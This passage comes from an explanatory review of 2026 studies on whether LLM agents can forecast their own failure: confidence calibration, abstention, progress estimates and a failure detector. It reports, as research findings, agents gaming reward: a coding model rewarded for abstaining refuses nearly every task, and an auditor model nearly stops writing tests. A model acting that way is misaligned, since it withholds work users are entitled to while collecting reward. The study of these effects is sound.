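| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The last two columns test whether the model was only tracking how long an attempt had lasted. If failed attempts run longer than successful ones, most late steps belong to failures, so a predictor that uses only the step number can do well. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, such a predictor did better than the trained model. But the trained model's forecasts still helped predict the outcome after adjusting for step number, whereas the untrained model's adjusted AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.53, close to the chance level of 0.5.

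A developer who can read a model's token probabilities may not need this training to get a warning of failure. In ALFWorld, the untrained model's average uncertainty about the tokens it wrote had an AUROC of 0.741, higher than that of the trained model's stated confidence. In the other two environments, the trained model's stated confidence was slightly better.

The form of the reward made little difference to how well the forecasts ranked successes above failures. Six versions reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop, compared with 0.56 for training without a reward for the forecast. One of the six used the plain-distance penalty, which favours forecasts of 0% or 100%. AUROC measures only the order of the forecasts, so this comparison doesn't show that misstated probabilities are harmless.

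### What the live agent learned

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own new attempts in ALFWorld, six per task. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the method. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, roughly 20%.

Much of this improvement came from learning that most steps belong to failed attempts. Failed attempts are longer, so only about 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps came from successful attempts, but its average confidence was 47.5%. Training lowered the average to between 8% and 16%. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that always stated the share of its steps that came from successful attempts would have scored about the same.

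All four versions rewarded something besides honesty. Two added a bonus of 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the agent's forecast, to discourage forecasts near 0% and 100%. The other two added a bonus for forecasts that differed from the average for the task. When the first bonus is added to the ordinary Brier reward, the forecast that earns the most reward on an attempt that is certain to fail is 14%, not 0%. This may explain why the two agents trained with that bonus had an average confidence of about 16%, roughly twice that of the other two.

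The early forecasts became more useful. In the first three steps, 56% to 66% of the most confident tenth of forecasts came from successful attempts, up from 49%. An agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format did not improve.

An agent's forecasts can rank successful attempts above failed ones because they reflect either how hard each task is or signs that an attempt is going badly. To separate these explanations, Hathidara compared successes and failures across tasks and within the same task.

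| AUROC in ALFWorld | Before training | After training (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| First three steps, all attempts | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| First three steps, average confidence for each task | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| First three steps, attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| First step, all attempts | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| First step, attempts at the same task | 0.53 | 0.45–0.60 |

The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it did not become detectably better at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. When Hathidara compared the agents on the same tasks before and after training, this ability fell slightly in all four versions, though each comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks and no change was statistically significant. Comparing only forecasts made at the same step also showed no clear gain.

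Some of this limit is unavoidable because all attempts at a task begin in the same situation, so even a perfect forecaster could hardly tell them apart at the first step. More evidence is available at later steps, but the trained agents used it no better than they did before training.

In TextWorld, the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose significantly in the first three steps when the comparison was limited to shared tasks. Over all usable tasks, it rose only from 0.476 to 0.506, which is still about as good as guessing. An agent trained only on the format reached 0.517, so the gain may not have come from rewarding accurate forecasts.

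Before work begins, these forecasts could help a developer decide which tasks to give to a stronger model or a person, but they help little in deciding when to drop a bad plan. The study trained each version only once, and most of the live results come from one small model.

### Learning when not to answer

A model can also act on its chance of failure without stating a number. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model that could either write a program or abstain. A second model, the auditor, tried to write a test that would expose an error in the program.

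During training, an algorithm repeatedly chose among eight sets of rewards to find those that led to the best results. The researchers scored a correct program at 1, an error caught by the auditor at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1 and an undetected error at −1. They changed the rewards over time because, with a fixed set, the auditor can find fewer errors and gain less from checking as the first model improves. With one fixed set, the auditor almost stopped writing tests.

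With changing rewards, the share of tasks on which the coding model submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share stayed at about 60% both with fixed rewards and when the researchers trained the coding model alone.

A model could achieve this just by abstaining often. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the model abstained on the right tasks by blocking it from abstaining and testing the programs it then wrote.

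| Test | Failures on tasks where it had abstained | Failures on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks similar to the training set | 86% | 58% |
| LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems | 99% | 85% |

When the model abstained, it would usually have failed. On the familiar tasks, it would have submitted a correct program in about one of every seven abstentions. On LiveCodeBench this almost never happened, though most of its attempts there failed anyway.

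It still scored lower overall on LiveCodeBench than the untrained model, which the researchers attribute to too much abstention. The scoring may explain this, because a wrong program that the auditor catches scores higher than an abstention. Without an auditor, abstaining would be the better choice on nearly all of those tasks.

Rewarding abstention does not reliably teach a model when to abstain. When the researchers trained the coding model alone and rewarded it for abstaining, it abstained on nearly every task. A model that usually fails can get more reward by always abstaining than by always trying, and may learn to do so before it learns which tasks it can do. The researchers ran the main experiment only once, so it is unclear how reliably changing the rewards prevents this.

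### Progress is not the same as a chance of success

An agent can be close to finishing a task and still be about to fail. For example, it might have found the right product and filled in the order form, but be about to choose the wrong size. Estimates of progress may still help an agent act, and *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested when they do.

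Simply asking for an estimate before each action made agents perform worse. On WebShop, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the agent said it was 80% finished because it mistook an available colour for one it had selected.

The agents' success rates rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the prompt included finished attempts with progress estimates that the same model had written after learning the outcome. When the estimates were random, the rates were 57.8% and 45.3%, so some of the benefit came just from seeing other attempts.

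The researchers used this result to design a training method called RePro. The agent estimates its progress as it works, then reviews the finished attempt and estimates its progress at each step again. Reinforcement learning rewards steps that increased progress according to the second set of estimates, and also rewards agreement between the two sets.

RePro first fine-tunes the agent on successful attempts with progress estimates written by another model. This taught the format, but after this stage alone the smallest agent completed none of the WebShop tasks. The full method raised average success rates by 5.8 to 11.6 points over ordinary reinforcement learning with a request for progress estimates. Part of this gain came from the initial fine-tuning.

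Ma and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that agents learned to predict failure. They report that the average gap in estimated progress between successful and failed attempts grew from nearly zero to between 6 and 32 percentage points, but the larger gaps come from RePro's hindsight estimates, which the agent made after learning the outcome. The training also pushes the agent's first estimate towards 0% on every task. This is sensible for an estimate of progress, but it means the first estimate can't be used to identify tasks that are too hard.

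### A detector that has never seen a failure

A model trained only on successes can still detect when something is wrong. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on fewer than 100 attempts by a tool-using agent, all successful, and used it to find the steps that had caused other attempts to fail.

The detector takes in a language model's internal activity at each step, compressed to 64 numbers, and learns how these numbers usually change during a successful attempt. When given a failed attempt, it reconstructs each step to fit that pattern and measures how much the real step differs. A large difference suggests a mistake, such as an invented fact or a bug in the agent's code.

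| Method | Flagged steps that contributed to the failure | Contributing steps found |
|---|---|---|
| One step chosen at random | 28% | 25% |
| GPT-5, asked to find the mistakes | 22% | 18% |
| Detector trained on successes | 44% | 48% |

The detector did better than GPT-5, but more than half of its flags were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for a standard anomaly detector that evaluated each step separately. On failures from different agents and tasks, the new detector's AUROC was 0.76.

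Successful attempts therefore contain enough information to help locate mistakes. But the model that uses them this way is separate from the agent and is trained to measure departures from the usual pattern. Fine-tuning an agent on the same attempts trains it to choose the next action, not to compare its work with past successes.

The detector also can't be used to estimate how likely an attempt is to fail. Yeh and colleagues use it only on attempts already known to have failed. They set its threshold so that it flags about 20% of the steps in successful attempts. If those flags were independent, 89% of successful attempts with ten steps would contain at least one flagged step.

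A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but would not give the probability of failure. Suppose a warning sign appears in 5% of successful attempts. The chance that an attempt with this sign will fail also depends on how often the sign appears in failed attempts and how often attempts fail overall, and neither can be estimated from successful attempts alone.

| Share of all attempts that fail | Share of failures with the warning sign | Chance of failure when the sign appears |
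|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% |

All three cases could produce the same set of successful attempts. The sign is unusual in the first case but doesn't predict failure, whereas in the third it is a strong reason to stop.

A detector of this kind can also miss bad habits that sometimes work, such as submitting code without testing it. If many successful attempts contain untested submissions, the detector will treat them as normal. To find out how risky the habit is, the developer has to count the failed attempts too.
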